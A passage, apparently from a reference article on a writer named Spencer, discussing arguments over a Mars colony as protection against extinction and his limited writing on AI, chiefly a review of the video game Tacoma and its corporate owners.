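The value of this insurance depends on how independent the two planets' risks are. If each planet had a one in a thousand chance of losing everyone in a given century, and the risks were independent, the chance of losing both would be one in a million. If the same thing threatened both, such as a hostile artificial intelligence, the second planet might add almost no protection. The post acknowledges that some risks are shared and that refuges on Earth would be much cheaper. A commenter added that a colony protects nobody until it can survive without supplies from Earth, and that no settlement in Antarctica, where conditions are far milder, can support itself.

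Spencer's objection does not answer the extinction argument, because it concerns who should govern a colony, not whether humanity needs one. Somebody could accept both and campaign for a democratically governed refuge. His mistake about tourism hid the issue, because a resort that depended on visitors from Earth would not last long after a catastrophe there, so it could not protect humanity from extinction.

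The two arguments conflict only if a private colony is the only kind humanity can get soon. *Practical Ethics* suggests that even fairly large inequalities might then be acceptable, since everyone gains from a lower risk of extinction. A good reply, which Spencer doesn't make, is that a colony would probably need many decades to become self-sufficient. Spending a few extra years on its constitution would therefore sacrifice very little protection against extinction, while a bad constitution could be very hard to change once one company controlled the air. Another commenter on the post came closer to Spencer's politics, warning that if avoiding extinction outranks everything else, power goes to whoever decides what counts as a threat.

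Spencer seems to have published nothing specifically on existential risk or longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The philosopher Émile P. Torres wrote the essays on longtermism that Salon ran.

### Artificial intelligence

Spencer has written little about AI either, and he appears to have no essay on the chatbots that have dominated the industry since 2022. Two earlier pieces might be relevant, though their headlines refer to the industry's owners and culture and don't mention AI. "Silicon Valley's dark heart", which appears in Salon's *Innovation* listings from the spring of 2018, is about Corey Pein's book *Live Work Work Work Die*. Pein went to Silicon Valley to look for investors but found none. *Corey Pein Went to Silicon Valley to Make It Rich* (Helmsworth, 2018) describes the book as a funny and frightening account of squalid Airbnbs, dismal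 pitch competitions and "aspiring autocrats". UnHerd published the other piece, "Tech's dark overlords", on 4 February 2019.

The piece that comes closest to being about AI is a video game review, *“Tacoma,” the next video game from “Gone Home” creators*, dated 6 August 2017. Salon's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists it as "The gig economy goes to space". The game takes place in the 2080s on a space station whose crew has disappeared. The player is a subcontractor named Amy, whose employer, the Venturis Corporation, seems to care more about recovering the expensive AI that ran the station than about finding the crew.

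Most of Spencer's review is about the staff. He treats the AI as company property that the owners value above them, and says little about what it can do. The staff earn "loyalty" points, which work like a retirement account but may be worthless at another company, and they get extra benefits for following the company's exercise program. One of them hopes to send a child to Amazon University. Spencer compares this with Uber, which was arranging car loans for its drivers and deducting the payments from their earnings. Later in 2017, Uber decided to close its own car-leasing business, which was losing thousands of dollars on each vehicle.

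Steve Gaynor, one of the game's two creators, told Spencer that they had started by asking who would be on a space station and why, not with a political message. They decided that by the time the game is set, the station would probably be there for tourism or industry. Two months later, Spencer made a similar guess about Mars.

Vice's *Tacoma Tackles Issues of Artificial Intelligence and Automation* treats the same game as a warning about the technology. The plot gives both readings some support, because Venturis staged the accident to get rid of a law requiring human crews, so that it could run its stations with AI alone. Spencer didn't give away the ending, but it would have supported his reading, because the AI helps the crew survive and the danger comes from an employer that wanted to stop paying human crews.
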